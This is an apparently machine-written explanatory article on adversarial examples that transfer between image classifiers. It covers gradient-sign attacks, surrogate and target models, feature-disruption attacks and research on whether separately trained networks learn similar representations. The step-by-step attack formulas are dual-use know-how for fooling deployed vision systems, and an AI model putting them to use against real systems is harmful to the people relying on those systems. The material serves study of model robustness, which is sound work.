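# Feature-disruption attacks on deep networks: attention maps, feature attribution and transfer between models

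## Adversarial examples and their transfer between networks

A feature-disruption attack tries to make an image classifier fail by altering a picture to damage the internal features a neural network computes from it. The change is so slight that a person would hardly notice it. The attacker can inspect only one network, and hopes that other networks rely on the same features and will fail on the same picture. Some of these attacks damage only the features that rank as most important according to attention maps (heat maps of the image regions that raised the score of a class) or attribution scores (estimates of how much a pixel or an internal unit contributed to the output).

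The attacks grew out of a discovery by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify any picture they tried, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Other networks with a different number of layers or different training pictures often misclassified the same examples. When they altered images of handwritten digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, a separate network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in either network, so the size of the change cannot explain the second network's errors.

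### From pixels to logits

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training, over this grid. At each position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and, in most networks, replaces a negative sum with zero. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. Each later layer applies its own filters to the feature maps from the layer before. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and parts of objects.

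In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a typical convolutional network. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by a layer of 4,096 units. It outputs 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, which recur in the literature on transfer, are larger convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them by self-attention, which computes how much each patch should draw on every other.

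A logit depends on the pixels in a very tangled way, but close to a given image a straight-line approximation will do. Simonyan and colleagues write the score S of a class near an image I as

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

where w is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel value. The sign of an entry tells whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the score, and its size tells how fast. To get all the entries at once takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, together one gradient computation. The backward pass also yields the derivative of the score with respect to every activation on the way down, and several feature attacks use exactly those.

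Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss J rather than the gradient of a logit. J is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. After training has adjusted the weights to lower J, an attack holds them fixed and changes the image to raise J.

### The gradient sign methods

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. It is usually 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16 or less in most experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

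The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 120, 200 and 64, and the gradient at those pixels is 0.03, −0.05 and 0.02. With ε = 16, the new values are 136, 184 and 80. If the loss changed linearly over that distance, it would rise by 16 × (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 1.6, and the probability of the true class would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

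Real gradients are far smaller per pixel, but real images have many more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a sign step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average slope is only 0.00001 per grey level, the linear estimate is that a step of 16 grey levels raises the loss by about 24. A rise of 1 cuts the probability of the true class by almost two thirds. Deep networks are not linear, and the estimate fails for large steps, but FGSM works often enough to be useful and needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change that works.

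An attacker with more patience can take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each. This is the iterated method (I-FGSM), which Kurakin and colleagues proposed in their paper on physical examples:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

Clipping keeps each value within ε of the original pixel and within the range 0 to 255. A common choice is T = 10 steps of size α = ε/T, here 1.6. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that this choice keeps the image within the ε budget even without clipping, since ten steps of 1.6 add up to at most 16.

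The third variant adds a memory. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, let each step follow an accumulated gradient g instead of the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients of different steps on one scale, because their raw sizes vary a good deal. The factor μ sets how much of the previous g carries over to each step. Transfer was best near μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. The method is called MI-FGSM.

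After a first small step, the three grey pixels have values of 121.6, 198.4 and 65.6. Suppose the gradient there is (0.04, 0.01, 0.05), so the middle entry has changed from negative to positive. I-FGSM uses only the current gradient, so it moves the middle pixel back up to 200. MI-FGSM also keeps the earlier gradient in memory. It adds the two normalised gradients, (0.3, −0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), to get (0.7, −0.4, 0.7). The middle entry is still negative, so the middle pixel falls again, to 196.8.

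### Surrogate, target and success rate

All three methods need the gradient of the network under attack, and computing it requires the weights, which an outsider rarely has. In a transfer attack, the outsider makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model that he or she can inspect, then submits it to the target model, whose internals are hidden. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) stress in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* that the attacker gets no feedback from the target while making the example, unlike in attacks that query the target. The example transfers if the target also misclassifies it. Any wrong class counts unless the attack is targeted, in which case the target must predict a particular class.

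The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. Some papers instead report a "fooling rate", which Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) define in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. The two measures can differ widely. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made examples on one copy of Inception v3 with an iterated attack that pushes the image towards the least likely class. Of the examples that fooled this copy, 13% also fooled a second copy, but the second copy misclassified 32% of all the altered images. Much of the gap must come from images the second copy gets wrong without any attack, since Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet pictures. Dong and colleagues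 avoided this problem by using only images that all their networks classified correctly.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

More steps make an attack stronger against the surrogate and, beyond a point, weaker against everything else. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran the three methods in a benchmark of transfer attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterated methods. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

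| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

Adding nine gradient computations to FGSM doubles its success rate on ResNet-50 but reduces it by about a third on the other two networks. Momentum raises the success rate on those two networks to slightly above that of plain FGSM, but about 85% of the images still fail to fool the vision transformer. Feature attacks try to improve this transfer between networks.

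The common explanation is that the iterated example overfits the surrogate. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and transfer as performance on new data. They argue that networks trained on the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, but that each also has pockets near an image where it alone misclassifies. An attack that greedily follows the surrogate's gradient can end up in such a pocket. They found that momentum keeps the steps pointing in a steadier direction, which may carry the image past the pocket.

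Several results fit this account. In their ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues compared copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Even between these copies, the plain iterated attack transferred in only 46% of cases, compared with 56% for FGSM. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, the success rate of I-FGSM on unseen networks gradually fell, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high.

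Dong and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that steps that keep their direction also produce a larger perturbation overall. In the example above, I-FGSM left the middle pixel where it began, while momentum moved it by 3.2. FGSM moves virtually every value by the full 16. Since larger perturbations transfer better, the weaker transfer attributed to overfitting may be partly due to I-FGSM using less of the allowed perturbation.

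Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the resulting images on Inception v3, which was not among the three. I-FGSM succeeded on 72.1% of images, compared with 37.8% using the best single surrogate. FGSM's success rate rose from 35.0% with the best single surrogate to 45.7%. FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget whether it attacks one surrogate or three, so its gain must come from a change in the perturbation's direction. Some of the direction that a single network supplies must therefore be specific to that network.

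### The argument for attacking features

If part of the gradient is specific to the surrogate, an attacker wants to follow the rest. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a classifier learns any signal that improves its accuracy, including both features of the object and "noisy" features that differ between networks. The loss at the output depends on both, so an attack on that loss may use its perturbation budget on the noisy ones. They propose suppressing the activations in a middle layer that belong to the object instead. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, also start from the idea that different networks share the most critical features. Both groups keep the MI-FGSM procedure and change only the quantity whose gradient it follows.

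The argument has three premises.

1. Different networks rely on similar features of the same image.
2. An attention map or attribution score computed on the surrogate finds those features.
3. A pixel change that disrupts those features in the surrogate also disrupts them in the target.

Transfer alone does not show that networks share intermediate features. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks learning similar functions. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. But the linear classifier has no hidden layers, so the two can agree without sharing any intermediate features.

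The second premise matters only to attacks that select which features to disrupt, not to those that distort a whole layer. Relying on it is a real risk for selective attacks, as Wang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge when they observe that the raw gradient at a middle layer is full of information specific to the surrogate.

The third premise does not follow from the first, because two networks may both have a feature that responds to a dog's ear in ordinary photographs but compute it with different filters. A faint pattern of pixels that suppresses the feature in one network could then leave it intact in the other.

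## Whether different networks learn the same features

Feature attacks depend on the premise that different networks rely on similar features of the same image. Researchers have tested this by examining the internals of separately trained networks. Their conclusions differ widely, partly because they define "the same features" differently.

### Four meanings of "the same features"

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have a layer of two neurons, and each network receives the same three pictures. The activations are:

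| Picture | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Terrier | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Lorry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A1 separates dogs from the lorry, and A2 separates the beagle from the terrier. B1 responds most to the beagle and B2 to the terrier.

In the strictest sense, A and B learn the same features if every neuron in A has a matching neuron in B whose activations rise and fall with its own. A and B don't meet this standard, because A1 has a correlation of 0.87 with both neurons of B, but A2's highest correlation with either is only 0.5.

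In a looser sense, two networks learn the same features if their layers span the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of each layer's neurons can express the same things. Measured as deviations from their averages, A1 is (1, 1, −2), A2 is (1, −1, 0), B1 is (2, 0, −2) and B2 is (0, 2, −2). B1 is therefore A1 + A2, and B2 is A1 − A2. Since the next layer first takes weighted sums and adds constants, it could get the same information from either pair.

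One can also compare the two layers by the distances between pictures instead of by individual neurons. In both networks, the two dogs are closer to each other than either is to the lorry. Every distance in B is 1.41 times the corresponding distance in A, so the two layers have the same similarity structure.

Finally, two networks may give the same answers even if they compute them differently. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two purely linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiplying the first layer by any rotation O and the second by its inverse leaves the output, W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, unchanged, although every neuron in between may change.

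### Matching neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained a network with five convolutional layers four times on ImageNet, each time from different random starting weights. The four copies had accuracies of 58.65% to 58.84%. For each channel in the first copy, the researchers found the channel in the same layer of the second copy whose activations correlated best with its own over the validation images. Some channels had nearly perfect matches. The share of channels with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, a second measure of dependence, gave similar results.

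A channel with no match in the other network may still represent something that network has learned. One network might use six channels to represent faces and the other five, which leaves one channel unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a map that predicts each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other's channels, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 channels gave a fair prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the third to fifth layers, the maps predicted poorly even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. The evidence for shared neurons is therefore weakest in the middle and later layers, which many feature attacks disrupt.

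Wider networks do not seem to learn more similar features. Brown and colleagues paired neurons between residual networks one to one to maximize the total correlation. The average correlation hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than a pair with random weights.

Within one network, it matters a good deal what each neuron computes, not just what the layer computes as a whole. Brown and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They mixed the neurons of a layer by a random rotation, froze the result and retrained the layers above it. Unlike the second layer in the linear example, the retrained layers could not undo the rotation. When the researchers did this to one layer after another, accuracy fell about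 as far as if the frozen layers had never been trained. But another training run will arrive at different neurons, so an attack that ranks single neurons on the surrogate may pick one that has no counterpart in the target.

Dravid and colleagues (2023), however, found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) include this work in the evidence they collect in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The finding is compatible with the low averages from Brown and colleagues, because those averages cover all neurons and Dravid and colleagues looked for ones that recur.

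### Matching subspaces

If neurons differ but subspaces agree, an attack on a whole layer could still hit something shared. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested this on VGG and ResNet networks that differed only in their starting weights. They recorded each neuron's activations over many inputs as a vector z. A set of neurons X in one network matches a set Y in the other if each vector in either set is close to some weighted sum of vectors from the other set. For a neuron x in X, the condition is

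dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ δ · |z_x|

where span(z_Y) contains all weighted sums of the vectors in Y, and δ is the tolerated error as a fraction of the vector's length. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the neurons of both layers, removes any that the other side cannot reproduce, and repeats until nothing more drops out. The score is the share of neurons left. Networks A and B above would score 1 if one first subtracted each neuron's average, as in the example.

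Real networks scored far lower, with a very low share in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. The share was higher near the input, where both networks process the same pixels with filters of only a few weights each. It was often higher near the output too, since two accurate networks must end up with similar answers. VGG-16 on ImageNet, which was less accurate in this experiment, did not show the rise near the output. Even layers with high scores had few matches between small groups of neurons.

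Wang, Hu and colleagues left open whether the networks really differ this much or subspace matching is a poor measure. Evidence for the second possibility comes from "stitching", in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a single trained linear map. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes a 2021 result that one such map closely matches the inner layers of convolutional networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. The subspace score for such pairs was close to zero. Huh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

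Both kinds of result can be right. A stitched network only has to pass on what the later layers need for classification, while the subspace test also counts neurons that contribute almost nothing. Attackers care mainly about the features a classifier uses, so stitching is probably the more relevant test for them.

### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected more generally to comparing subspaces. A subspace doesn't capture how strongly the activations vary in each direction, so a direction with little variation counts as much as one with a lot. The comparison also becomes uninformative when a layer has as many neurons as there are images. In the example with three pictures, almost any two pairs of neurons would match perfectly, because two lists of three deviations nearly always span the same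 plane.

They proposed comparing similarity structure instead, with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per neuron of the first layer, and let Y be the same for the second layer. Subtract from each column its average. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. YᵀX contains the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. The numerator has a second reading. It equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, two grids that record how similar each pair of images is in each layer. CKA therefore compares networks by how they arrange the pictures, and the layers may have different numbers of neurons.

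For networks A and B, the four dot products between their neurons are 6, 2, 6 and −2, and their squares add up to 80, the numerator of CKA. The denominator is √40 × √160, which is also 80, so CKA is exactly 1 even though no neuron in B matches A2.

A network C that has only the neuron A1 cannot distinguish the beagle from the terrier, yet its CKA with A is 36 / (√40 × 6) = 0.95. A network with only A2, which separates the dogs but barely responds to the lorry, scores 4 / (√40 × 2) = 0.32. CKA gives most of the weight to the contrast between dogs and lorry because that contrast dominates network A's activations. Two networks can therefore have a CKA close to 1 even if only one of them can distinguish two of the classes.

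Reordering a layer's neurons, rotating the layer as a whole, multiplying all its activations by the same number or adding a constant to a neuron does not change CKA. Scaling some neurons more than others does change it. For example, tripling A2 does not change the subspace but lowers the CKA with the original layer to 0.6.

To check the measure, Kornblith and colleagues trained a ten-layer convolutional network ten times on CIFAR-10 and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in every other copy. With linear CKA, the most similar layer was the one at the same position 99.3% of the time. With measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique that finds the most correlated weighted sums of two sets of neurons, the rate was between 1.4% and 15.1%.

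They also found that two copies agreed mainly in a few strong directions. The second-to-last layer had 64 units, but the copies shared only about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. The copies share a small part of each layer that accounts for much of its activity, which helps explain why the same kind of network can look similar by CKA and dissimilar by subspace matching.

### Similarity by layer and architecture

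Copies of one network are the easiest case, but an attacker's target usually has another architecture. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) computed CKA for 20 convolutional networks from torchvision, a public library of trained models. The average similarity between two networks was 0.45, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, two small networks for mobile devices, were the most alike at 0.57. VGG11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet201, a far deeper network with many more connections between its layers, were the least alike at 0.32.

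These scores are hard to interpret because they combine layers from all depths. A network compared with an exact copy of itself would also score below 1, since its first layers differ from its last. Scores for individual pairs of layers ranged from 0.02 to 0.99. Similarity was highest in early layers, lower in the middle, and rose again in some of the final ones. Layers at the same relative depth tended to be the most similar. When Klause and Bunzel averaged only over pairs at similar relative depths, the scores for whole networks ranged from 0.40 to 0.75.

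Part of the peak at the start may come from the software. The highest-scoring layer type, which came first in every network, was DataParallel, a wrapper that runs a model on several graphics cards and learns nothing itself. But the general pattern agrees with the neuron and subspace studies. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews work on vision networks, also concludes that early, middle and late layers in one network tend to match the corresponding layers in another.

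Vision transformers differ more from convolutional networks than convolutional networks do from each other. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares the two families using CKA and Procrustes similarity, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Architectural family was the best predictor of similarity. The transformers formed a tight cluster, the convolutional networks formed a looser one, and pairs from different families scored consistently lower. The grouping held on CIFAR-10 images, which differ from the models' training images. The transformers in the cluster included DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions, so a shared training objective cannot explain their similarity.

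The two families also differ in how features change with depth. According to *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), Raghu and colleagues (2021) used CKA to show that a vision transformer's layers are much alike throughout, while a ResNet's layers change progressively, so that each mostly resembles its neighbours. A middle layer of a ResNet may therefore have no obvious counterpart in a transformer. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with momentum fooled VGG-16 four times as often as they fooled a vision transformer. One would expect that order from these similarities, but two targets are too few to establish a link.

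### Why features might converge

The simplest explanation for the similarities is shared data. Kornblith and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 and others on CIFAR-100, and found that the two sets had similar early layers but different later ones. Both sets were much less similar to untrained networks, so architecture alone does not produce the resemblance. Photographs share statistical regularities. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse patterns, structure at many scales and a characteristic distribution of coarse and fine detail, and cites recent evidence that similar representations ultimately come from such structure in the data. On this account, two networks share edge detectors because edges describe almost any photograph well.

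Data cannot explain why the later layers of the two CIFAR groups differed. They differed because the classes did, so the training objective seems to matter more there. Networks with the same labels must produce similar outputs, and the layers just before the output have to prepare them. Objectives without labels can have a comparable effect. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes a 2023 finding that models trained with the same self-supervised objective, which uses the images themselves in place of labels, tend to learn more similar representations even when their architectures differ. This finding does not fit easily with the transformer cluster in *The Triangle of Similarity*. The training objective and the architecture probably both contribute, and which one looks stronger depends on the models in the sample.

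Task difficulty may also matter. A hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two networks that solve a hard task have less room to differ. Huh and colleagues extend this argument to training on many tasks at once, where each additional task rules out some representations that would have worked for the others.

Scale is the most disputed cause. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as their layers become wider, and does so sooner in early layers. Huh and colleagues suggest that a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation for a task, if one exists. They add that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, which may keep large ones from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways. The effect of width can be proved in some simplified models. Simon and colleagues explain that when a layer computes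 random features, its similarity structure stabilizes as more features are added, just as the average of many dice rolls does. This would explain how wide networks can agree in similarity structure without sharing neurons, as Kornblith's and Brown's results together suggest.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

Huh and colleagues combined these causes into a broader conjecture, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks with different architectures, objectives and even types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and texts correspond to the shadows, and a sufficiently capable model would recover the reality that produces them.

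For images, the main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is a comparison of 78 vision models. The paper groups the models by how many tasks each one solved in a varied benchmark, then measures how similar the models within each group are on photographs of places. Its measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes the k images closest to a given image in each of two models and counts the share that appears on both lists. Models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common, while the weak models differed from one another as well as from the strong ones.

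Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, replied that part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Linear CKA between two layers of independent random numbers is roughly d / (n + d), where d is the number of neurons in each layer and n the number of images. With 1,024 neurons and 1,024 images, two unrelated layers score about 0.5 rather than 0. Wider models can therefore look more alike even when they have no more in common. Deeper models can too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and more pairs give more chances of a high score by luck.

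Their remedy is to shuffle the images in one model, so that its activations for the beagle line up with the other model's activations for, say, the lorry. Any similarity that remains is an artefact. They repeat this 200 times, take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, and rescale the real score s:

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the raw score is the highest over all pairs of layers, τ is calculated from the highest score in each shuffle.

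Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to pairs of one image model and one language model, the setting in which the original hypothesis is strongest. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour measure is k / (n − 1), about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 images, and does not depend on width. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are, and they call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

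The correction also matters for the studies of image classifiers. Kornblith's result on width uses uncorrected CKA, so some of the rise towards 1 could be an artefact. The average of 0.45 between torchvision networks also means little without the score for unrelated activations of the same size. The pattern by depth is more reliable, since early layers also match better across networks in the neuron-matching and stitching experiments, which do not use CKA.

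You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the emphasis on neighbours. Unlike the measures that did not survive the correction, the one that did looks only at nearby items and ignores exact distances. To separate these two differences, they connected all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest possible network of links, and counted the links that two models shared. This covers the whole collection but still ignores distances. Agreement on the links survived the correction and generally grew with model size. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, similarity weakened and the trend flattened, both for nearby items and for the whole collection. Models therefore seem to converge on which items belong together, at every scale, and much less on the precise geometry.

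Even in its weaker forms, the hypothesis may not extend to the classifiers in most transfer experiments. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to models that must do well at many tasks, and warn that a system built for one purpose may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A network trained only to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes is closer to a single-purpose system. Huh and colleagues also concede that some convergence may occur because researchers tend to build similar models on similar hardware.

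Philosophical critics accept much of the measured similarity but reject the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint as a probability distribution over events. A distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations rather than a common grasp of the world. This distinction hardly matters for a feature attack, because if two networks both recognise boats by the water around them, an attacker who disrupts the water features in one has a reasonable chance of fooling the other.

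## When similar features let an attack transfer

Shared features help an attacker only if the same pixel change disrupts them in both networks. Comparing the networks' features on ordinary photographs cannot show whether it does.

### Changing pixels and changing features

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analyse a case simple enough to settle by proof. Two networks compute exactly the same function from different features. The first turns an image x into a list of H features, φ(x), and its score is a weighted sum of them:

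f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network has the features Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, meaning that it mixes the features in a way that another matrix can undo. Its weights are Qᵀw. As in the two-layer example from Brown and colleagues, the matrices cancel, so both networks give every image the same score:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the pixels of an image x, the result x + δ is also an image, so both models' scores change by the same amount. The attack therefore transfers perfectly for any Q.

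Suppose the attacker could add the same change d directly to both networks' features. The first score would change by w · d and the second by (Qᵀw) · d. These changes are equal for every d only if Qᵀw = w, which means that both networks give their features the same weights.

In the example with the beagle, the terrier and the lorry, suppose the score is A2, which separates the beagle from the terrier. Network B can compute the same score, apart from a constant, as (B1 − B2)/2. Subtracting 1 from the second neuron lowers the score by 1 in network A but raises it by 0.5 in B. But a pixel change that lowers A2 by 1 and leaves A1 unchanged also lowers B1 by 1 and raises B2 by 1, so the score falls by 1 in both networks.

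Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much harm a feature change does on average when Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the most harmful d points along w. The share of the harm that reaches the second network is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This is negative as often as it is positive, so half the time the change pushes the second score the opposite way. Its average size is about

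√(2 / (πH))

or 3.5% for H = 512, the number of features in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a small residual network. Four times as many features would only halve this average. Strong transfer becomes rare much faster, since the chance of a share of at least t is no more than 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). With 512 features, the chance that a fifth of the harm carries over is below 1 in 10,000. The paper describes the harm itself as falling exponentially with H, but by its own formulas only the chance of strong transfer does.

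To test the distinction on trained networks, the researchers trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would move them all into another chosen class, adding it either to the pixels or to the activations of a hidden layer. Both versions fooled the surrogates. The pixel perturbations fooled the other copies about as often or slightly less often, while the activation perturbations rarely fooled them. The exceptions came mostly from the earliest layer they tried, where the copies have probably diverged least. Larger activation perturbations worked better on the surrogate but no better on the other copies, and optimising against as many as seven copies at once did not seem to help either. Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in language and multimodal models,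 where changes to internal representations transferred only if the models' representations were closely aligned.

A feature-disruption attack is a pixel attack in this sense, because it calculates its objective from the surrogate's features but sends the target an image. The theorem therefore does not rule out such attacks. In the theorem's setting, they would transfer perfectly, as would any other altered image, because the two networks agree on every possible input. Real networks agree on most photographs, but it is an open question how far they agree on images that no camera would produce. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

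### Which objectives depend on the surrogate's coordinates

Gupta and colleagues do not consider whether two networks would lead an attacker to the same perturbation, but a short derivation in the same linear setting can answer this.

The simplest objective is the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original. Let Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The squared distance is ΔᵀΔ in the first network and

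(Q⁻¹Δ)ᵀ(Q⁻¹Δ) = Δᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹Δ

in the second. The two agree for every Δ only if QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so only if Q is a rotation or a reflection. If Q also enlarges everything by the same factor, the distances differ but the best perturbation does not.

Another objective multiplies each feature by the derivative of the score with respect to that feature and sums the products. The derivatives are w in the first network and Qᵀw in the second. The second network's sum is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w · φ(x + δ), so the objective is the same in both networks for any invertible Q.

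For example, an attacker might have the budget for one of two pixel changes. The first shifts A1 by 2 and the second shifts A2 by 1. An attacker who maximises distance in A picks the first. B is a reflection of A enlarged by a factor of 1.41, so the distances in B are 2.83 and 1.41, and the attacker makes the same choice. If A2 is tripled and the next layer divides it by three, the network still computes the same function, but the distances become 2 and 3, and the attacker picks the second change. The weighted sum does not depend on this rescaling. If the score is the original A2, the first change moves it by 0 and the second by 1 in all three networks.

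The result for the weighted sum also holds when the later layers are nonlinear. If the first network's later layers compute a function h of its features, the second network computes h(Qu) from its own features u. By the chain rule, its derivatives are Qᵀ times those of the first network, and the matrices cancel again. They still cancel if the attacker averages the derivatives over several altered copies of the image. But the cancellation fails if the attacker treats neurons separately, for instance by keeping only those with the largest products, because Q can spread one neuron's contribution over many others.

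Distance attacks need two networks to have similar geometry, the kind of similarity CKA measures. Weighted attacks need less agreement between the features, but they depend on the later layers for their weights. If those layers rely on features peculiar to the surrogate, the attack will target those features.

In the linear setting, the weighted sum is the score, so an attack on the output would transfer as well as a weighted feature attack. The linear case therefore doesn't show that weighted feature attacks beat ordinary ones. Any advantage of feature attacks must come from the ways real networks compute different functions.

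### Non-robust features

Networks may share features that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", which *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) summarises as patterns in the input that are predictive but brittle. For example, the photographs of beagles in a training set might tend to have a faint regular grain in the fur. A network could gain accuracy by using the grain, even though a change of a few grey levels would erase it or replace it with the grain typical of terriers. A person would still see a beagle in the altered picture. A second network trained on the same photographs could learn to use the same grain, and one perturbation would then fool both.

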